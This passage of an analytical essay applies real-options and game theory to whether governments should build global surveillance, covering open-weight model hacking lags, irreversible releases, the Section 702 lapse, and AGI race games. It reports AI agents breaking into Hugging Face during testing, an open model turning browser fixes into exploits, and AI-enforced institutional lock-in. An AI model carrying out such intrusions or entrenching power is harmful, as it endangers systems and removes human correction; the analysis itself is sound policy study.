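| Years needed to build | Last safe start date | Chance of learning by then | Wait, then build if still ignorant | Wait, then drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 10 | 63% | 62.6 | 59.0 |
| 2 | year 8 | 55% | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 5 | year 5 | 39% | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| 7 | year 3 | 26% | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| 9 | year 1 | 10% | 51.9 | 42.9 |

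If building takes nine years, governments have only one year to learn, and waiting until the deadline is worth 51.9, hardly more than committing now. Drifting is much worse than committing now in that case. Drifting is better than committing now only if the last safe start date is more than about four years away. Governments that doubt their own discipline therefore have less reason to wait.

These figures depend on the assumption that governments can't stop once they have started. If they could abandon a half-built system without loss, they could begin in year 5, go on learning until year 10 and cancel the project if defense turned out to dominate. That would be worth 62.6, the same as if they could build the system overnight, even if building took nine years. A standby system would also be worth 62.6 if governments could be sure that nobody would misuse it in the meantime. A long building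 time is therefore a disadvantage mainly because large projects are hard to stop once they have begun.

### When the deadline is unknown

Real governments would not know that foreclosure was coming in year 10. Suppose for simplicity that surveillance takes no time to build and that foreclosure can come at any moment, at a constant rate h.

While governments wait, each year brings roughly a chance k that they learn the truth, which raises their prospects from 50 to 70. It also brings roughly a chance h of foreclosure, which lowers them from 50 to 40. Waiting is better when

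20k > 10h,

or when learning arrives at more than half the rate of foreclosure. If governments have a 10 percent chance each year of learning the truth, they should wait as long as the yearly rate of foreclosure is below 20 percent.

The earlier rule gives the same answer when q is replaced by h/(h + k), the chance that foreclosure comes before the truth is known. If surveillance can never be undone, waiting is better when this chance is below two-thirds, that is, when h is less than twice k.

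The rule is stricter for anyone who thinks a failure of decentralized defense would be worth −900 instead of 0. Foreclosure would then lower the expected value by 550 instead of 10, so learning would have to arrive 27.5 times as fast as foreclosure.

Not knowing when foreclosure will come lowers the value of waiting. With both rates at 10 percent, foreclosure comes after ten years on average, and waiting is worth 55. If governments knew that it would come in exactly ten years, they could wait until the last moment to build, and waiting would be worth 62.6.

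This version of the problem also has no deadline if both rates stay constant. Governments that have received no news after five years are in the same position as on the first day, so if waiting was right then, it is still right. But the rate of foreclosure probably rises as inputs get cheaper and more people acquire the capability. Governments with a 10 percent chance of learning each year should then build as soon as the foreclosure rate passes 20 percent. They would have to estimate that rate from things like the price of equipment and the number of laboratories.

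A long building time doesn't affect whether to wait if the rate of foreclosure is constant. At a rate of 10 percent a year, construction that takes five years has a 61 percent chance of finishing before foreclosure, whether it starts now or later. If an unfinished system does no harm, committing now is worth 46.1 and waiting is worth 49.1. Both are worth less than before, but waiting is still better. Building time does affect the decision when the risk of foreclosure is concentrated around some date, because construction that starts late is then less likely to finish in time.

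### Catastrophe during the wait

An attack could also succeed while governments are still deciding, even in a world that will eventually be defense-dominant. Let c be the yearly rate of catastrophes during the wait that surveillance would have prevented, and assume that it is the same in either world. A catastrophe leaves people with 0 instead of the 50 they would have had from surveillance, so with immediate building, waiting is better when

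20k > 10h + 50c.

A given chance of catastrophe therefore counts five times as much against waiting as the same chance of foreclosure. If the annual chances of learning and foreclosure are both 10 percent, governments should wait only if the annual chance of catastrophe, c, is below 2 percent. Even if foreclosure were impossible, the limit would be 4 percent.

Few people could say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below such a limit. Experts disagree even about the Cold War, which historians have studied in detail. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on recorded near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. That implies a risk of at least about 1 percent a year. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis alone at one in three to one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the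 probability was always very low.

If surveillance takes five years to build, people are exposed to this danger for those five years even if work starts now, so only the extra exposure from starting later counts against waiting.

### How fast capabilities spread

Artificial intelligence provides some of the best current measurements of how fast a capability spreads. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, so anyone can download, modify and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers. Researchers can give both kinds of model the same tests to estimate how long only a few companies control a new ability.

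In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, in which the open-weight model had to have the higher score, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

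*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, and AISI regards this comparison as weaker evidence than the first because it used few such networks.

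In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the newest figure, a lag in hacking of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. These numbers show no clear trend, since AISI found the lag shrinking and Epoch found it growing slightly.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and that companies don't always release their most capable closed models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on difficult attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier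 US models by a wide margin*. Even if the true lag is twice as long as estimated, it is only about a year.

That lag is much shorter than the time it would take to build global surveillance. Suppose a closed model gave its users a weapon that only surveillance could contain, and an open-weight model matched it six months later. If surveillance took five years to build, the last safe start date would have been four and a half years before the closed model appeared. A one-year lag would make that date only six months later. Governments could gain more time by preventing the release, but not by waiting to see what the model can do in the public's hands.

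None of the models in these tests is such a weapon, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. In biology, there may be no lag at all for some tools. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an expert assessment supported by some 30 countries, 23 percent of the best-performing AI tools for biological research have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

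### Whether anyone can take a capability back

AISI writes that when a developer releases an open-weight model, the developer's means of control "are lost permanently". The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reaches the same conclusion, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a summary on a small AI news site.

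Governments might still be able to monitor the largest models for a while by watching data centers, since few people own the equipment those models need. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier, and sometimes more recent ones. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, and within about a year similar performance is available on machines that data center inspectors would never see.

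Nuclear weapons are a partial exception to the idea that a capability, once created, exists forever. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that we could un-invent nuclear weapons in an important though qualified sense. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which exists only in people and is passed on mostly by working together. If bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, and the designers retire without training successors, a later generation would have to redo much of the work.

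The history of the first bomb supports them. Many physicists expected producing the uranium and plutonium to be the hard part. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

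Uninvention would be slow, however, and every country with a weapons program would have to take part. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes it as unmaking a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with losing tacit knowledge only one part of the process. Existing warheads would also remain until someone dismantled them.

Bostrom's claim and MacKenzie and Spinardi's fit different technologies. A bomb made from glass and a battery would need no skilled team, so even a ruined civilization could rebuild it from memory. An AI model's weights are fully explicit knowledge, because a copy can do whatever the original can. A dangerous pathogen probably falls somewhere between the two claims, since the instructions fit in a file but the laboratory work takes practice. If AI models became good at coaching people through that work, the need for practice would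 be less of an obstacle. Foreclosure is therefore most likely to be permanent for capabilities that anyone can copy without learning a craft.

### Whether spread helps defenders

Supporters of openness object that the spread of a capability also strengthens the people who defend against it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one of those models, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

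Epoch tested one form of this problem in October 2026. When the developers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, they publish the fix some time before users receive it, which shows attackers where to look. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A defense therefore protects people only once they have installed it, which may be well after its invention.

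Defenders can also get a capability before everyone else does. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This supports giving defenders early access, which developers can do without publishing the weights. However, someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and may leave out a small hospital.

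If the objection is right, it changes the probabilities in the running example. Suppose the spread of dangerous capabilities raised the chance that decentralized defense holds from 0.4 to 0.5. Governments that lost the option of surveillance would then get 50 on average, the same as under surveillance, so they would lose nothing from foreclosure. Spread might also speed up learning, because more people would be testing the defenses. If openness adds two percentage points to the yearly rate of foreclosure, it is worth that risk when it adds more than one point to the rate of learning, as long as it doesn't also make a catastrophe more likely.

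This is most plausible in software, where a company can send the same repair to millions of machines in a day. In biology, a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone, while someone who wants to start an outbreak may need only one working sample. That difference remains even if publishing dangerous research lets more scientists work on countermeasures, as supporters of openness argue.

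## Whether global surveillance could be undone

Governments that fear foreclosure could build global surveillance early and plan to take it down if defense turns out to dominate. Whether this plan is better than waiting depends on φ, the probability that they would take it down. Suppose q, the probability of foreclosure during the wait, is 0.3. With the other invented numbers as before, waiting is worth 70 − 30 × 0.3 = 61 and committing now is worth 50 + 20φ, so committing now is better only if φ is above 0.55. In Pindyck's pollution model, φ was the share of a cost that society could recover, which an accountant might estimate, but estimating φ here requires forecasting whether people will give up an unusual amount of power.

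### What governments would have to remove

The equipment would be the easiest part of a global surveillance system to dismantle. In 2011 the British government shredded the hard drives that held its new national identity register, soon after Parliament repealed the law that created it. But only about 15,000 people had identity cards by then. A worldwide system would hold recordings of everyone, and anybody with access might have kept a copy.

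A legislature can end legal powers by repealing them or letting them expire, if it still has the authority to do so. The institutions that use those powers are harder to remove because many people come to depend on them. Bostrom expects that a system like his freedom tags could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and save money on courts and prisons. He rightly counts these effects as benefits, but they would also give voters, even those who had never worried about engineered pandemics, a reason to keep the system after its original purpose had gone, because crimes such as burglary would rise again without it.

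Surveillance also changes the people who live under it. Bostrom fears that people may become guarded and conventional if they believe everything they do is recorded. Such people are less likely to start a campaign against surveillance, and they may stay guarded after it ends.

Suppose governments must repeal the powers, disband the institutions, and destroy the equipment and data, and each step independently has an 80 percent chance of success. Then φ is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is slightly too low to justify committing now. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a parliament strong enough to repeal the powers could probably disband the institutions too. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, φ would be 0.8.

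Removal may also get less likely the longer a system runs. Bostrom quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argues that even if the authorities respected the law for many years, the system would be "difficult to dismantle", and too powerful if it fell to people who would misuse it out of panic, malice or overconfidence. Years of good behavior are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. If the chance that such people take over for good is 5 percent a year, the chance that nobody has done so falls below 0.55 in the twelfth year. At that rate, governments that would need more than twelve years to find out whether surveillance is necessary should not adopt it on the grounds that they could remove it later.

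### Why global reach makes a difference

Some of the most intrusive regimes of the last century ended because of other countries. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. It still could not save the regime in 1989, after Hungary opened its border with Austria and the Soviet Union declined to send troops. Most East Germans could also see another way of life on West German television. Under a global system there would be no foreign army to defeat the rulers, and no freer country for their subjects to watch or flee to.

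The economist Bryan Caplan thinks outside influence also affects the rulers themselves. In a chapter he quotes on his Econlib blog (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes last only if power passes to successors who still believe in them. A regime with free rivals has to expose its future leaders to those rivals' ideas or fall dangerously far behind. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders away from such influences. Caplan therefore considers movement toward world government the great political danger.

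In a later post at Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He admits that this is a guess, and it averages over futures in which nobody ever builds a world government, so the risk for people who did build one would be higher. If the chance of a world government were 20 percent, for example, and a lasting tyranny could arise only through one, the risk given a world government would be 25 percent. Even that figure would not determine φ, because surveillance could also outlast its usefulness by a century without being totalitarian.

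According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, a stable totalitarian regime would need to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours calls this a tall order. That is reassuring about a dictator who starts from today's world, but much less so about one who captures Bostrom's system, because its builders would already have done much of this work.

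An alliance of independent states might run the system instead, with each keeping its own army and courts. A member that objected to abuses could then leave, which would make φ higher. But even one country outside the system could harbor an attacker, so the freedom to leave would protect people from abuse by the monitors while making the surveillance less effective at preventing attacks.

### Lock-in through artificial intelligence

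Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people grow old, change their minds or refuse. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march. Bostrom suggests in a note that a centralized police force of AI systems might reliably suppress any resistance.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this worry for institutions run by AI that can do whatever human workers can. The AI's operators could store a detailed description of an institution's goals digitally, with enough copies and error correction to preserve it almost perfectly. They could check the AI systems against that description and reset any that had drifted. Human institutions change partly because each generation of staff replaces the last, but an institution run by AI would not need new generations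 of staff. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years if it was also much stronger than any opponent.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. He responds to the objection that the effects of today's choices will fade, as those of most past choices have. He argues that the causes of past change, such as death and new technology, may not last. AI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely, people might live far longer, and invention may slow once technology nears its limits.

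Both works argue that lock-in could happen, but neither shows that a surveillance system would cause it. Their arguments also depend on AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them. Without that reliability, a government run by AI might drift as human governments do. Reliable AI systems might also preserve a good commitment as easily as a bad one. For example, the builders of a surveillance system could design its AI operators to shut it down on a fixed date, or when an agreed test showed that defense dominated. That would raise φ considerably, as long as no later ruler could rewrite the instruction.

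### Evidence from East Germany and China

East Germany is close to a best case for dismantling surveillance. Citizens began occupying Stasi offices in December 1989, the organization was gone within months, and from 1992 people could read their own files. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch looked for effects that outlasted the Stasi. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so a simple comparison of heavily watched places with others could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in how keenly the Stasi's district offices recruited, which account for roughly a quarter of the variation between counties in informers per resident. Two neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border could be much alike and still have different numbers of informers per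 resident.

After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The study compares counties with more informers to counties with fewer, so it doesn't show what a country with no secret police would have been like. Informers were colleagues and friends, and learning that a friend informed on you may damage trust more than learning that a camera recorded you.

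In the running example, dismantling surveillance restores the full 100. If lasting damage reduced this to 90, committing now would be better only if φ were above 0.69, instead of 0.55. If the damage were more than 22.5, waiting would be better even if governments were certain to dismantle the system.

Newer surveillance technology may be better at preventing protests like those that brought down East Germany. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. Because more people protest on fine days, they tested whether the purchases worked by comparing how much fine weather increased unrest in different places. The increase was smaller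 where authorities had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both government and private customers, and became more likely to export.

Facial recognition therefore weakened one source of pressure for change while creating companies with an interest in its survival. This is a reason not to assume that surveillance systems will keep failing as the Stasi did, but it doesn't establish that a regime using them is permanent. The evidence comes from towns in a country that was already a dictatorship, and many people in a town without protests may still want the government to go.

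### A sunset clause comes due

Legislators often try to keep surveillance reversible with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they renew it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had one since Congress enacted it in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Officials estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary on a community news site. The data also includes Americans' communications with targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant.

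Congress extended Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and it came due again in April 2026. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reported that the House rejected a five-year extension with some changes, blocked an 18-month extension without any, and then agreed to a stopgap until April 30. Congress then passed a 45-day extension. The main dispute was whether agents should need a court's approval to search the data for Americans, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On June 11 the House voted down a further extension and its members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

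The surveillance itself continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire and companies must still obey them. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Similarly, after the law's predecessor, the Protect America Act of 2007, expired, the surveillance court ruled that orders issued under it were still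 binding.

Supporters also began looking for replacements before the power was gone. According to the Congressional Research Service, two senior senators urged the administration on June 6 to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In November, Clayton and two other officials asked Congress to restore the law, and some legislators hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. The outcome was still open on November 18. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, so it has a strong interest in keeping the program.

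The sunset clause helped opponents because they only had to block an extension rather than pass a repeal. If Congress does nothing before March, the agencies will generally have to seek a separate court order for each target. But the lapse doesn't show that Congress found the program unnecessary. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* reports that Democrats had refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. A dispute over an appointment could just as easily have ended a program that people needed, which might be fatal in an offense-dominant world.

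Legislators may also have to decide without knowing how agencies use a power. In its March ruling, the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records that the law requires. The administration was supposed to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13, but in late October two senators complained that it was still secret. The FBI's own count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Legal limits may have greatly reduced this use of the system, though the count may omit searches made through those filters.

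The proposed warrant rule would protect only Americans. Most of the people whom Section 702 targets cannot vote for the legislators who decide its future. If a few powerful countries ran a global system, billions of people would be in that position.

### Powers that ended and ways to divide control

Some surveillance powers have ended for good. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards at the start of the Second World War and kept them afterward. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticized the continued use of a wartime power, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. In the United States, Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the bulk program two years later. The agency had stopped using a narrower replacement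 by 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

So φ is not zero in a country with independent courts, a free press and elections. But the British cards lasted almost seven years after the war, and the American program ended only after Snowden leaked it. He gave his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and then found refuge in Russia. Under global surveillance, he would have had nowhere to go, and the monitors might have noticed him copying the files.

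Bostrom would guard against abuse by dividing control. Under his "structured transparency," the system works only if several independent parties give permission, and each official sees only the information they need. In one variant, software that detects something suspicious sends an anonymized version of the recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly hard to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. The builders might subvert the project, flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and even a well-run system might inspire others to build versions without the safeguards.

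Divided control could raise φ substantially. Suppose surveillance can continue only while four parties all permit it, and that if it proves unnecessary, each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, which is enough to make committing now better than waiting. But a party might also refuse when surveillance is needed. If each has a 2 percent chance of doing so in an offense-dominant world, the system fails there about 8 percent of the time. This lowers the value of committing now from 61.8 to 59.5, which is less than the 61 from waiting.

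These figures also depend on the parties being independent. Four agencies that answer to the same president would provide little more protection than one. Four rival governments would provide much more, but they might also refuse permission to win concessions on trade or territory.

### Who would hold the option

A deeper objection is that the people who could dismantle a bad system are the ones who benefit from it. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because later generations could choose to end civilization if it went badly. The post replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future would be very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to do so. It quotes a similar argument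 by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz about settling space. Future people with good values might decide against settling space, but they would probably have done it fairly well anyway, while the worst outcomes come from people who would never reconsider.

The same reasoning applies to surveillance. Considerate rulers might dismantle an unnecessary system, but life under it would have been tolerable. Cruel rulers would make life much worse and would keep the system. A simple average of the two cases therefore overstates the value of reversibility.

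Suppose that good and bad rulers are equally likely, and that life under surveillance is worth 80 with good rulers and 20 with bad ones, so the average is still 50. Good rulers always dismantle an unnecessary system and bad rulers never do, which makes φ 0.5. The original formula then values committing now at 60. But in a defense-dominant world, the outcome is worth 100 under good rulers and 20 under bad ones, an average of 60. Committing now is therefore worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54, which is 6 less than the original formula gives and equals what it would give if φ were 0.2.

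The formula needs a φ that gives more weight to the cases in which people lose more by keeping surveillance. They lose 20 under good rulers and 80 under bad ones, so

φ = 0.2 × (chance of removal under good rulers) + 0.8 × (chance of removal under bad rulers).

Even if good rulers were certain to dismantle the system, φ would exceed 0.55 only if people had at least a 44 percent chance of removing it under bad rulers. Safeguards that rely on the rulers' consent hardly affect that chance. A sunset clause helps only if the rulers can't intimidate the legislature, and divided control helps only if they can't replace the others who share it.

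The objection is weaker for surveillance than for extinction, because hardly anyone would want to end civilization, even in a bad future, but most subjects of a cruel monitoring regime would probably want to end the monitoring and would lack only the means. If people reliably overthrew bad rulers and left good ones alone, φ would be 0.8 in this example. This is not absurd, since past tyrannies have sometimes provoked revolts, but a system that can stop almost any small group from preparing an attack could probably also stop one from preparing a revolt.

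The objection also counts against waiting. One commenter on the post points out that keeping options open includes keeping bad options open. After the wait, a ruler who wanted power might build surveillance even though research had shown that defense dominates. Suppose the chance of this is one in four whenever surveillance is still possible, and that foreclosure is equally likely in both worlds. Waiting is then worth 57.5 instead of 61, and committing now is better if φ exceeds 0.375. This threshold is lower than 0.55 but still well above the 0.2 that results when only good rulers ever give the system up.

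## When rivals can commit first

The analysis so far has assumed a single decision-maker choosing between waiting and building surveillance. In reality, several governments would choose separately, and if one waited, another might decide the outcome first. Preemption, which means committing early because a rival might commit first, can lead governments to build surveillance systems that all of them would have preferred to delay.

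### Why a shared option loses value

Few investment opportunities are as safe from rivals as a forest owner's. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2000) wrote that the real-options approach notably fails to account for competitors. Grenadier (2002) found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, starts from an extreme case in which two firms can seize the same opportunity and whichever acts first gets all of it. Suppose both would like to wait until the opportunity is worth twice what it costs. Each has a reason to move slightly before the other, so they keep bringing their plans forward until the opportunity barely covers its cost and the value of waiting is gone, even though both firms know what they are giving up.

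In Weeds's main model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to begin research toward the same patent, whose value changes at random. Once a firm has begun, it has a constant chance at every moment of making the discovery, which ends the race, so a head start helps but doesn't guarantee victory. If the firms rush, one begins early and the other follows later. The leader begins when leading and following are equally attractive, because if leading were better, the rival would have begun a little sooner. The leader therefore expects to gain no more than the follower, and both do worse than they would under a joint plan.

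Fear of preemption also weakens uncertainty as a reason to delay. Mason and Weeds (2010), in *Investment, uncertainty and pre-emption*, found that as uncertainty grows, the return a lone investor should wait for before investing rises without limit, but the return a leader who faces preemption should wait for never exceeds a certain level.

### When rivals still delay

Competition doesn't always destroy the option to wait. In Weeds's model, a firm that starts early hurries its rival, which now risks losing the patent. A firm that foresees this may prefer to wait. Weeds compares such firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

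Joint delay is stable if neither firm could ever gain by starting research before the date that suits both. This is more likely when the patent's value is volatile, when firms discount the future heavily, or when research takes a long time to succeed, so that a head start is worth less. Even then, the firms may still rush, each starting only because it expects the other to. Weeds calls this somewhat irrational, because both would gain by delaying. But a firm that delays alone does worse, so it needs some reason to trust its rival to wait.

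Rivals can also wait too long. In Weeds's model, two cooperating firms would start one project fairly early and the other later, but firms that fear a race may both wait until well after the first project should have begun. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, found that firms delay too long when followers benefit from what early entrants do. Each firm then waits for the other to go first. Governments might do the same with vaccine research if they could all use the results without paying for them.

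Building in stages could give rivals time to respond to each other. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds that firms able to invest in stages can restrain preemption to varying degrees, and that they earn less when they invest more aggressively. Extreme preemption is still possible. A government that built surveillance gradually would reveal its intentions before it gained control, and this might calm its rivals or set off the race.

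### Two blocs in the running example

Suppose that two equally strong blocs must each decide whether to wait or to start building a worldwide surveillance system. As before, q and φ are zero, so there is no foreclosure and nobody can dismantle surveillance. If both blocs wait, they learn which world they live in and each gets 70, as the single decision-maker did. If only one commits, it controls the system and gets 50, while the other has to live under it and gets 20. If both commit, each has an even chance of ending up in control, which is worth 35. These payoffs are also invented.

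| One bloc's choice | Its value if the other waits | Its value if the other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 20 |
| Commit | 50 | 35 |

Joint waiting is stable because a bloc that committed alone would get 50 instead of 70. Joint commitment is also stable, because a bloc that waited alone would get 20 instead of 35. Game theorists call both outcomes Nash equilibria, meaning that neither bloc can gain by changing its choice alone. Two blocs that understood the situation perfectly could still both commit and get half of what they would get by waiting.

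Let b be the probability that the other bloc commits. Then

value of waiting = 70(1 − b) + 20b = 70 − 50b,

value of committing = 50(1 − b) + 35b = 50 − 15b.

The net value of waiting is 20 − 35b, where b is the probability a bloc assigns to the other bloc committing. It is 20 when b is zero, as it was for a single decision-maker, and falls to zero when b is 4/7, or about 57 percent. A bloc should therefore commit if b is above 4/7.

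A bloc that considers its rival equally likely to wait or commit should still wait, but waiting is worth only slightly more than committing, 45 compared with 42.5. Foreclosure can remove that advantage. If q is 0.3, joint waiting is worth 61 to each bloc instead of 70, and the threshold for b falls from 57 to 42 percent. Each bloc also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a bloc that does not want to build surveillance may still commit if it believes its rival is afraid enough to commit.

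A simpler approach treats the rival's move as a random event. According to *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of option games, analysts can model competition as an added cost of waiting or as the risk of a sudden loss. Suppose the rival commits at a constant yearly rate g, and surveillance takes no time to build. A bloc that is still waiting when this happens gets 20 instead of the 50 it could have had. With decisive news arriving at rate k and foreclosure at rate h, waiting is better when

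20k > 10h + 30g.

If k is 10 percent a year and foreclosure is impossible, g must be below about 6.7 percent. But as the survey notes, this approach doesn't explain why the rival acts. In the two-bloc game, each bloc's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do, so reassurance can change g.

Reassurance alone would not be enough if a bloc valued sole control more than joint waiting. Suppose committing alone were worth 80 instead of 50. Each bloc would then do better by committing, whatever the other did, even though both would prefer waiting together to committing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but would both do better if neither did.

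### The race to artificial general intelligence

Several recent papers examine which of these games describes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets the smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x, so its expected gain, before subtracting c, is (½ − x)(A − B).

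If this gain exceeds the shared cost c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, joint restraint is stable, though joint acceleration is too. For example, if winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and acceleration raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, the gain is 24. Joint restraint is then stable if c is more than 24.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws a similar distinction between building superintelligent AI and pausing. If losing control of the AI would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable when the chance of losing control is above 10 percent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation, although preemptive strikes make the rivalry less stable.

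David Tan argues that shared risk can fail to deter anyone. He posted his paper in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region* and later retitled it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper is theoretical and estimates none of its parameters from data.

Tan's players are two risk-neutral states, and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI. The leader pays a sunk cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π, it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whichever of them deployed it. So

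leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and leading is better once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region."

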